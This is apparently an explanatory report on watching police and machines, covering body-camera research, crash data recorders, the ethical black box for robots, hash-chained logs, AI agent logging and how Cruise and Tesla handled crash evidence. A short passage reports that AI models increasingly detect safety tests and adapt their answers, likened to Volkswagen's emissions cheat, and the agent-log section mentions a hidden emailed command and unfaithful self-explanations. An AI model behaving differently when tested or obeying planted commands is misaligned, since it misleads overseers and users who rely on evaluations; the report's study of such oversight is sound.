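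In *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies. On average, police use of force was 6.8% lower with cameras, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 19.5% lower to 7.9% higher. Assaults on officers were 15.9% higher, but that interval also included zero. Complaints against officers were 16.6% lower, and the interval, from 30.0% to 0.7% lower, excluded zero. But Lum and colleagues could not tell whether officers were behaving better or people were complaining less about the same behaviour. Someone who knows the police have a video may decide a complaint is hopeless, or may drop a false one.

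The review also found signs that cameras reduce force more when officers have little choice about when to record. This fits the theory that recording works by making people expect to be caught, since officers who can choose when to record have less reason to expect that.

Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies of police reform, ten of them on body cameras. Use of force fell by 11% and complaints by 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. These figures also cover training and other reforms, so they are only indirect evidence about cameras. In the two studies where participation was voluntary, the average reduction was 31%, perhaps because the officers who volunteered were willing to change.

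Nobody has shown that awareness of the camera causes the changes that do occur. The College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021), a British summary updated in October 2026, notes that none of the three reviews it draws on directly tested how cameras are supposed to work. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most citizens did not remember whether the officer had worn a camera. A camera can hardly restrain people who do not notice it, although it can still produce evidence.

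### What a police camera can show about sousveillance

These trials test whether people behave differently when they wear a camera that belongs to their employer. The results are evidence against the idea that a camera alone produces good conduct. Officers in Washington wore cameras and knew that a record existed, yet their reported behaviour hardly changed.

But a bystander's phone films the officer, while a body camera points outward at everyone else. The department cannot decide whether to release the bystander's video, and the officer cannot know who will see it. An officer who trusts colleagues to be lenient might reasonably fear a stranger's video more than the department's. The department, however, can discipline the officer directly, while the stranger has to persuade someone else to do so.

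The Washington trial also had no control group free from filming, because civilians with phones could still record the officers without body cameras. The result could therefore mean that phones had already restrained the police as much as any camera could, or that neither kind of camera had much effect. A trial of sousveillance would need to vary whether citizens record, and a police department cannot randomly assign that as it can body cameras.

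A camera can also fail to protect the person holding it. *The Whole World is Watching Its Own Snuff Film* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2026) recounts that Alex Pretti was filming federal immigration agents just before they killed him. One death cannot establish what happens on average, but it shows that filming armed people does not reliably restrain them.

Police cameras also record people who have done nothing wrong. Couture-Carron and Saulnier (2025), in *That Came Back to Haunt Me*, interviewed 33 women who had survived partner abuse or sexual assault. Twenty-six supported police use of body cameras, but 30 had concerns, including that footage of their reactions to trauma might later count against them. This worry is more about surveillance than sousveillance, but sousveillance can also expose victims, as when a bystander publishes a video of a police call.

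The trials provide even less evidence on the third premise, that a record can reach someone able to act on it. According to the College of Policing, most studies of court outcomes could not show whether anyone had captured the relevant footage or used it in the case. Lum and colleagues found that research had not addressed whether cameras increase accountability. Footage could determine the outcome of an individual case even if cameras did not change average behaviour.

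### The panopticon without an inmate

Fernandez (2026) explains in *These AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras Are Everywhere—and People Have Had Enough* that Bentham designed the panopticon so that a prisoner could be watched at any moment without knowing it. Even an empty tower can therefore control prisoners, because those who fear punishment and believe a guard may be looking behave as if the guard were there.

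A robotaxi running fixed software has no such belief and fears no punishment. If a pedestrian steps towards the kerb with a phone held up, the car may slow down because it has detected a person near the road, but it would do the same if the pedestrian were holding an umbrella. Filming therefore gives the pedestrian no extra protection, and the premise about restraint is false for the car itself.

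The operator's managers do have beliefs about who is watching, and they can lose money or a permit. If they expect outsiders to film their cars, they have a reason to fix dangerous behaviour. This restraint works more slowly than the restraint that being filmed is supposed to place on a police officer, because somebody at the company has to receive the video, find the fault and change the software. But the correction can reach every car in the fleet, including those that nobody films.

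Observation can also reveal more about fixed software than about people. A police officer may be polite on video and brutal off camera, but a car that does not respond to being filmed will drive the same way without a camera present, provided that the software, traffic, weather and other inputs are the same. A stranger's video of one car may thus reveal a fault in thousands of others. However, a video from the pavement can seldom establish that the conditions were the same.

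Even software without beliefs can behave differently under inspection if its developer writes it that way. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during a test. The company, rather than the software, intended to deceive, but inspectors who relied on the test were still misled.

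Some AI models can recognise tests without a developer writing a rule for it. OpenAI says that its newer models often do so, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Their behaviour in tests may therefore differ from their behaviour elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

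Danaher's objection about trust is much weaker for machines, because a robotaxi will not be offended if a passenger records it, and nobody needs to prove good faith to a delivery robot. The operator might still object, and could ban recording as a condition of the ride. The dispute would then be between the passenger and the company, as the question of accountability already was.

### A light switch that responds too late

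Mann has a separate argument for watching machines that does not depend on anyone feeling watched. It comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system using information about what it is doing. Mann applies it to *humanistic intelligence*, which arises when a human is part of a computer's feedback loop and the two are closely intertwined.

This arrangement has six signal paths. The human senses the surroundings and acts on them through the body, and the machine does the same through its sensors and its actuators, such as motors. The other two paths connect the human and the machine. In one, the machine senses the human, which Mann calls controllability and identifies with surveillance. In the other, the human senses the machine, which he calls observability and identifies with sousveillance. If either connection is missing, the feedback loop is broken.

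A bicycle responds to its rider and gives immediate feedback, so a rider who squeezes the brake feels the bicycle slow down. *Sousveillant Cities and Media*, by Mann and his co-authors, contrasts this with a modern car, which may record a driver's speed and location but reveals little about itself. The paper argues that there is a conflict of interest when only the manufacturer can understand a machine, and that as machines do more of the watching, people will need the right to record and understand both the police and machines.

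Mann built an art installation, *Digital Lightswitch*, to show what happens when feedback fails. Its one button toggles a light. Mann added a random delay of three to five seconds and made about 10% of presses have no effect. People often pressed once, saw nothing happen, and pressed again, which cancelled the first press before the light had come on.

The missing feedback does a lot of damage. Suppose each press has an independent 90% chance of registering. Someone who presses twice quickly ends up with the light on only if exactly one press registers, which happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Someone who presses once, waits five seconds and presses again only if the light is still off succeeds 99% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). The switch is equally unreliable in both cases. An indicator that lit up whenever a press registered would let the impatient user do just as well, without making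 the switch faster.

The installation illustrates observability, but it is not a study of how people use ordinary machines, because Mann chose the delay and the loss rate to cause as much frustration as possible. In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. For the first three seconds after a press, a user who sees a dark bulb cannot tell whether the press is delayed or lost.

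By this standard, seeing a machine is not enough to make it observable. A bystander's video may show a robotaxi stopped in a junction, but not whether the car detected an obstacle, lost a sensor or requested remote assistance. Mann's argument therefore supports a duty on makers to reveal what their machines are doing, which goes further than a right to film them.

His pairing of surveillance with controllability is less convincing. Some machines have to sense people before people can control them, as an automatic door does before it can open, but sensing alone is never enough to give people control. A camera network can sense a person all day without giving that person any control over it.

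The feedback argument also applies more narrowly than the argument about power. It is strongest for a person who is using a machine and can correct it, as a cyclist can. A pedestrian in front of a robotaxi cannot correct the car. Better feedback might help the pedestrian get out of the way, but it would not oblige the operator to explain a collision or pay for it.

### Sensing the sensors

To watch a machine back, people first need to know what it can sense. Mann's examples of sensors that make this difficult include cameras hidden inside streetlights and a motion sensor with the identifying numbers ground off its chips. *Metaveillance* is his word for sensing sensors and their capacity to sense. Someone might use it to find a hidden microphone or to map where a security camera could recognise a face.

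Mann describes a sensor's reach with a complex-valued function ψ, by analogy with quantum mechanics. Its squared magnitude, added up over time, increases as a person gets closer to the sensor. For a camera, this total is also usually larger directly in front of the lens than towards the edges of the picture. A distant face may cover less than one pixel, so that neither a viewer nor an algorithm can tell that a person is there. At closer range the camera may detect a person, and closer still it may identify who it is.

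If a wave keeps its shape as it moves, then ψ(x, t) = ψ(x + Δx, t + Δt). For small steps, this gives an equation for a wave travelling in one direction at speed c. Allowing for both directions gives the standard wave equation, ∂²ψ/∂t² = c² ∂²ψ/∂x², which d'Alembert discovered in 1746 and which applies to sound, light and radio.

The practical step is to make the wave appear to stand still. Suppose that a speaker emits a steady tone and a microphone picks up cos(ωt − kx), where x is the distance between them, ω sets the frequency and k is ω/c. The apparatus multiplies this signal by the original tone:

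cos(ωt − kx) × cos(ωt) = ½ cos(2ωt − kx) + ½ cos(kx)

The first term on the right oscillates at twice the original frequency, and a filter removes it. The second term depends only on position. If a row of lamps moves through the space with the speaker and displays this term, a long-exposure photograph shows a wave fixed in the air around the microphone. Mann built a version with 35 lamps in 1974.

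The method uses well-established physics to make a sensor's reach visible. Mann treats ψ as a probability of recognition, but it is not one yet, because it isn't scaled so that the probabilities add up to one, as the wave function is in quantum mechanics. To turn ψ into a probability, somebody would have to measure how often a particular algorithm recognises people at each signal strength. The calculation also starts from the signal that the sensor receives, which outsiders usually won't have if the sensor belongs to a company.

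A map of this kind could still be useful after an accident. If it showed that a pedestrian had been well within range of a robotaxi's cameras, the operator could not easily argue that the car had been unable to see the pedestrian. The map would not show whether the software had detected the pedestrian or what it did next, and that information would exist only if the car had recorded it.

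## Recorders and logs inside the system

A machine can record its sensor data, its software's decisions, the commands sent to its motors and the motors' response. Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian. Sensor data can show whether the pedestrian was visible to the car, and the record of decisions can show whether the software treated the pedestrian as something to stop for. If the log contains a command to brake but the car did not slow down, the brakes are a more likely cause than the software. An investigator with only the car's speed could tell that it did not slow down, but not which part failed.

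### From aircraft to robots

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder for robots modelled on the flight data recorder, which larger aircraft began to carry in 1958. A modern flight data recorder stores more than 1,000 values, including control positions, component condition and autopilot settings. It runs continuously and overwrites its oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives its usual capacity as 17 to 25 hours, compared with as little as 30 seconds for a car's recorder.

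A car's event data recorder (EDR) keeps data only from around a crash. Until then, it holds readings such as speed and braking in temporary memory and constantly replaces them. When a crash exceeds a set severity or an airbag fires, the recorder copies the latest readings into permanent memory. The crash may cut off the battery, so a capacitor supplies the power for copying. According to *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, about 99.5% of light vehicles of model year 2021 had a compliant recorder, although the rule does not require manufacturers to install one. A car can badly injure a pedestrian without firing its airbags, and some groups asked the regulator to change the trigger to include crashes with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

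UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-like roads while a human driver stays ready to take over. The regulation requires these cars to carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD records when automated driving starts or stops, when the car asks the driver to take over, when an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends, and when the car detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running.

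These entries mainly establish who was driving. If a driver blames the car for a crash, but the log shows that the driver took back control ten seconds earlier, that claim will be hard to defend. Who was driving is less certain when the handover and the crash happen almost together, because the recorded times need only be accurate to within a second. However, the regulation requires entries with the same timestamp to show their order. It does not require the DSSAD to store the car's speed or any pictures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN working group did not regard settling liability as a primary purpose of the DSSAD.

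A robotaxi has no driver on board who could have taken over, so investigators need to know more about what the software did. On 24 June 2026 a UNECE forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These vehicles must store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, UN News (2026) reported. An April correction to the draft required images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

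NHTSA, the US regulator, treats EDRs and automated-driving storage as separate matters. In *Event Data Recorders* (2026), it declined an engineering group's request to add a standard for automated-driving storage to the EDR rule because the request was outside that rulemaking's scope. A robotaxi could therefore comply with the EDR rule without storing anything about what its software detected.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box, a recorder for robots. Like a flight recorder, it would run continuously, but it would also record the software's decisions.

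| Recorder | What it stores | How often | How much it keeps | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight recorder | Controls, sensors, components, autopilot settings | Continuously | Usually the latest 17–25 hours | Nothing; it is always running |
| Car EDR under the new US rule | Speed, accelerator, brake and, in many cars, steering and other systems | 10 times a second before a crash | 20 seconds before a crash | A sufficiently severe crash or a fired airbag |
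| UN Regulation 157 storage | Handovers, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures | Once per event | Entries up to its storage limit | Any event on the regulation's list |
| Ethical black box | Sensors, motors, commands, decisions | About every 2 seconds for motors and 10 for camera images | The latest records that fit | Nothing, apart from extra entries for events such as user commands |

### What a car does between samples

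A car at 35 mph covers about 15.6 metres a second. If its recorder takes two samples a second, the car travels about 7.8 metres between them, which is well over its own length. At ten samples a second, it travels about 1.6 metres. The recorder can also miss short actions. If the car brakes for 0.3 seconds, a recorder sampling twice a second has only a 60% chance of capturing it (0.3 ÷ 0.5). At ten samples a second, it will capture the braking in three samples.

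The 2024 US rule raises the sampling rate from two to ten times a second for seven values: speed, accelerator or throttle, brake, engine speed, anti-lock brakes, stability control and steering. It also lengthens the recording from 5 seconds to 20, so each value has about 200 readings instead of about 10.

In the study behind the longer recording, Virginia Tech researchers found that five seconds missed the start of evasive steering in 64% of intersection crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. Using data from everyday driving, they estimated that 20 seconds would capture drivers' actions before a crash in 90% of cases. The 20 seconds is needed for intersection crashes, and 12.3 seconds would be enough for the other two types. General Motors told NHTSA that eight seconds was more than enough, and the engineering body SAE International said that the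 extra time would nearly always show static conditions. Both may be right about many crashes, but a record of how a car approached a red light is valuable when the dispute is about who ran it.

Even with faster sampling, the timing of readings relative to the impact remains uncertain. The rule allows a reading labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. At 35 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in that time. An investigator who treats the labels as exact could therefore put the car on the wrong side of a stop line.

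Car makers do not have to meet the new standard yet. In 2024 the regulator set a deadline of 1 September 2027 and rejected a gradual phase-in, noting that makers met much shorter deadlines in Europe and Japan. After the industry petitioned for more time, the 2026 rule postponed the start to 1 September 2028. From then, 25% of the EDR-equipped vehicles a large maker produces must comply, and the share rises each year to 100% on 1 September 2031. Small makers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

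The makers had argued that recording 20 seconds of data required more memory and larger capacitors, and that some of them might disable their recorders if they could not redesign them in time. In 2024 NHTSA said it did not share this concern, but in 2026 it gave the same risk as a reason for delay. A safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected that the upgrade required only minimal software changes and a little memory. NHTSA estimated that it would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder, which makes the group's objection look reasonable. The threat to disable recorders was credible mainly because fitting them is voluntary.

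Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder (EDR) belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others can access it only under listed exceptions. This protects private drivers' privacy, but it also means that a robotaxi company that owns its cars owns the evidence they record.

### The ethical black box, field by field

Winfield and colleagues published their draft standard in 2022 and invited comments. It applies to social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the black box, so the black box cannot affect how the robot behaves.

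The box contains one record about the robot, one about the box's contents, and as many records of the robot's operation as fit. Each record includes its size, a date and a time, and ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents.

The record about the robot has fields for its name, version, serial number, manufacturer and operator, the name and version of the black box, and the contact details of a responsible person. The draft makes the responsible person compulsory but the operator optional, so an investigator would have someone to contact but might not know which organisation operated the robot.

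The record about the box's contents gives the number of stored records, the position where the next one will go, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. An investigator can use it to check whether the stored records cover the time of the accident.

The remaining records describe the robot's operation:

| Fields | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Robot's own clock | Whether the robot and the recorder agree on the time |
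| Motor command and actual motor position | Whether a motor carried out the software's command |
| Touch, infrared and line-following sensors | Whether the robot touched something, was near something or left a marked path |
| Gyroscope, accelerometer and temperature sensor | Whether it turned, jolted or overheated |
| Battery level and Wi-Fi status | Whether it was losing power or its connection |
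| Microphone clip and camera frame | What was happening nearby |
| Text command and text reply | What command the robot registered and how it replied |
| Decision code and reason | Which action the software selected and, if stored, why |
| Manufacturer's own fields | Anything else that the maker wants to record |

The draft includes a sample from a simple wheeled robot. A shortened version looks like this:

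```
RD
ebbT 16:40:20:000
actV 001:-175.54
actV 002:102.09
irSe 006:0.23
decC 0020:obstacle detected
chkS CFA3569A
```

"RD" marks robot data, and the next line gives the time, 16:40:20. The two "actV" lines give the angles of the left and right wheels. Infrared sensor 6 reads 0.23, while most of the others read 0.05. The software therefore registered an obstacle on the right and selected action 20, a left turn. The record cannot show whether the sensor detected a real object, such as a vase or a cat, or was faulty.

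All the fields in the table are optional except the robot's clock and the checksum. Some fields should be optional, since a robot without a camera has no frames to store. But every robot of this kind makes decisions, so we would make the field for decisions compulsory. Otherwise a robot could comply with the draft and store almost nothing that explains an accident. The draft also has no standard field for the robot's position, although Winfield and colleagues had listed position in 2020 among the things a black box should record. The cleaning robot's log in the broken vase case was also missing its position.

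The draft sets no minimum storage time. At its suggested rates of one motor and sensor record every two seconds and one camera frame every ten, a robot produces 36 records a minute. A box with room for 400 records would start overwriting them after about 11 minutes. If a resident fell and nobody came for an hour, a robot that kept running would have erased its record of the fall. A full day produces 51,840 records, most of them small, and the images take up a few gigabytes. That much data is easy to store, but it would include a picture from inside someone's home every ten seconds.

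### Staged accidents

In their 2020 framework, Winfield and colleagues worked through an invented accident on paper. Rose, an elderly woman, climbs on a chair, falls, and lies on her kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her. Her care robot should have raised the alarm. Rose remembers little, and a paramedic saw the robot moving about aimlessly. The robot's log has no entry for the fall, but it shows faulty sensor data and that the robot repeatedly lost its connection to the home's central hub. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the request.

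A cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which probably damaged its sensors. The log could show that the sensors were failing, but the investigators needed her account to suggest why. They then use *why-because analysis*, in which they test each suspected cause by asking whether the effect would have happened without it. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Working sensors alone would not have been enough to raise it, because the alarm also depended on the hub. The case illustrates the method but cannot test it, since the same people invented the accident and the evidence.

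Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe a later exercise in which they used real equipment to stage an accident in a Bristol laboratory in February 2024. One volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker in a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things. Others played his co-worker and supervisor Mike, a second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, and an engineer represented the manufacturer. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot beforehand. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

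In the story, Paul and Mike argue and Mike falls. Mike says Paul used the suit's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and resumes work without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. He later says the suit stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The senior manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

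The suit's black box stored 12 values once a second. Six came from sensors on the upper-arm muscles and from the resulting decisions to move the elbows. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a minor fault on the day, the box captured no muscle-sensor data.

The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement by the suit during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not, but they had low confidence in this because the muscle data was missing. The sampling rate may also have been too low to capture a quick shove, which can begin and end within a second. A person can also push with the shoulder while hardly bending an elbow.

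The log was much more useful for investigating the falling box. All the values went to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. They were right; the organisers had disconnected it as part of the plot. The log supported Paul, who was injured, against a manager who blamed him, though he had still broken the safety rules. The investigators recommended a fail-safe so that a power cut could not freeze the suit under load.

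Winfield and colleagues call the evidence of power loss unambiguous, but they also report the investigators' concern, which seems justified, that a row of zeros could come from a fault in the recorder. They propose a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. Zeros would then suggest a recording fault if the heartbeat was normal, or a robot failure if it was missing.

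The exercise had no comparison group of investigators without the log, so it cannot measure how much the log improved their conclusions. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had co-written the 2020 framework, but the investigators still found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but worried that a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

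These investigations follow aviation practice, which aims to prevent the next accident. To encourage people to speak openly, aviation rules may forbid using information from a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Such an investigation can lead to a safer robot, but compensation or a penalty would have to come from a separate process with its own access to evidence.

### Detecting changes to a log

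The checksum in the ethical black box can reveal accidental damage to a record. It offers little protection against forgery, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum and anyone who alters a record can calculate a new one.

A *hash chain* makes later changes easier to detect. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In the chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

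hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

A toy version starts with a fingerprint of zero. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the speed recorded in the entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Speed | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mph | 10 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 mph | 10 × 20 + 24 = 224 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 mph | 10 × 30 + 0 = 300 | 9 |

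Suppose the operator sends the final fingerprint, 9, to a regulator the same evening. If somebody later changes the second speed to 15 mph, the second fingerprint becomes 21 and the third becomes 16, which does not match the regulator's copy. Deleting the second entry changes the final fingerprint to 6. In this toy version, a forger could easily find a different speed that gives a matching fingerprint, but a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 makes that practically impossible. The regulator's copy is essential because an operator that held the only copy could alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it.

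A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system made it. If a faulty sensor measured 24 mph when the car was doing 34, the chain preserves the wrong speed. It also cannot show that the log is complete. The software may never have logged the pedestrian, or the operator may have removed an entry before calculating the fingerprints. Kacianka and colleagues wanted records to be sound, complete and tamper-proof, and a hash chain helps only with tamper-proofing.

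### What an AI agent's log should contain

An AI agent acts by sending requests to other software, so its log can include every request instead of periodic samples. Suppose that an agent managing a clinic's calendar cancels forty appointments overnight. To find out why, the clinic would need four kinds of information:

- *Identity.* The log should name the agent, the version of its AI model, the company running it and the account it used. If several agents share an account, the clinic may be unable to tell which one cancelled the appointments.
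- *Instructions.* These include the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and any outside text that the agent read. An email containing a hidden command to cancel everything would point to an attacker.
- *Tool calls.* A tool call is a request to another program, such as the calendar. The log should give its time, exact inputs and result, including any error message.
- *Approvals.* The log should show who approved an action, when, and what they saw on the screen. A receptionist who agreed to "tidy the calendar" did not knowingly approve forty cancellations.

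The software around the agent should write this log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. The one-way flow of data into the ethical black box has a similar purpose. The agent's explanation of its behaviour is worth keeping, but it is weaker evidence than the tool calls, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the action. A complete log would also contain patients' details and extensive information about the staff's daily work.

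### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and check how it operates. The clinic's calendar agent would probably not count as high-risk.

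Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For most other systems, the article does not list fields or set a sampling rate.

Article 19 requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the operator (the "deployer"), which must also monitor the system. Other EU or national laws can change the period. If all the logs are on the developer's servers, the operator may have none to keep. Six months may also be too short for a job applicant who discovers a year later that software rejected the application.

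These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and biometric identification, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Robotaxis are largely outside these articles, because the Act leaves the approval of road vehicles to separate EU legislation.

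## When the company under scrutiny holds the record

Recorders and logging requirements make it more likely that evidence of an accident will exist, but they do much less to get it to an injured person, a regulator or a court. In San Francisco in 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise had video of one of its cars dragging a woman along the street, but left the dragging out of its first two written reports. In Florida, Tesla told the people suing it over a 2019 crash that it did not have data that had reached its servers within moments of the collision.

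### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan drove away. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had known and what it had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with California's utilities commission, and it gives an unusually close view of how a record moves through a company:

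| Time | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| Minutes after the crash | Staff had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging |
| 10.04 pm | Staff made a slower, 21-second version for journalists |
| 12.16 am | Press staff, who did not know about the dragging, drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her |
| 2.14 am | The full 45-second video became available, but no alert went out |
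| 2.23 am | Photographs from the scene, some showing a trail of blood, were in the incident database |
| 3.45 am | A director told the emergency chat channel that the car had moved again. Asked whether the woman was under it, the director replied "I believe so" |
| 6.28 am | Staff received a link to the full video |

More than 100 Cruise employees, including some who briefed officials that day, knew about the dragging before the briefings began. The company's leaders decided to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They assumed officials would ask about anything important.

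Playing the video was a poor way to tell anyone about a serious injury, because it had no sound and combined the views of nine cameras, with the dragging visible in one of them. Internet trouble also interrupted several of the calls. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the part showing the dragging did not play on the call with NHTSA, and Cruise's employees did not mention the dragging in their spoken summary. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the whole video, but a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw.

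Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the full video on 3 October, before it filed its first written report that afternoon. That report still omitted the dragging, as did a second on 11 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and had complained that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

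NHTSA therefore had the recording within a day of the crash. The problem was the company's own account of it, which a busy official may well read first. Journalists were worse off, because Cruise never told them about the dragging, even after it had the full recording. Its executives were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had blamed Cruise for the first impact. The executives were right that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, and the short video proved it.

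### What Cruise admitted

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. In favour of the law firm's view, Cruise gave NHTSA the video, and its employees said they had shown it without difficulty to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies and discussed the dragging with them. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at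 length but does not cover General Motors' own. A company may admit a charge partly to avoid a trial, but we still give the admission more weight, because the form asked specifically for post-crash details and Cruise knew the most important one both times it filled the form in.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. It had already agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. General Motors settled with the injured woman for at least $8 million, Claims Journal reported. Cruise's chief executive and a co-founder resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut a quarter of its workforce. The fines were small by comparison, and losing the permit earlier probably did more harm to the business than both of them.

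### The Standing General Order

Cruise had filed its incomplete reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021. The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises.

Under the version in force in 2023, a company had to report a specified crash within one calendar day of receiving notice of it and file an update on the tenth day. If it later learned anything materially new, it had to update the report by the 15th of the following month. Each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation.

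Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and amended four more of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add details about the software and the incident. This suggests that the omissions were not only due to the chaos of one night. The civil settlement also required Cruise to report to NHTSA every 90 days for two years on its mileage, software updates, safety measures and traffic violations, including violations that somebody had observed without issuing a citation.

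A third amendment to the order took effect in June 2025 and relaxed the timetable. Companies now have five days to report the more serious crashes. Robotaxi operators report minor crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed. The longer deadline gives companies time to check their facts, but it would have changed little for Cruise, which knew about the dragging within hours and omitted it again on the ninth day.

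NHTSA publishes data from the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA still sees all three, but without the narrative, a pedestrian who filmed a crash cannot compare the recording with what the company told the government. In Cruise's case, this comparison would have exposed the omission.

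### The crash data from Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to be supervising it, but the dispute over the data could have arisen in the same way with a driverless car.

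The Tesla compiled a "snapshot", a package of data about what its systems had detected, processed and commanded before the crash. It sent this to Tesla's servers and received an automated confirmation. Moments later the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla probably later deleted the copy in the company's central database.

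About two months after the crash, a highway patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

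The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the front camera and a diagnostic log. It said it had searched its servers under the two identifiers it uses for such files, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the highway patrol, which had kept them for five years.

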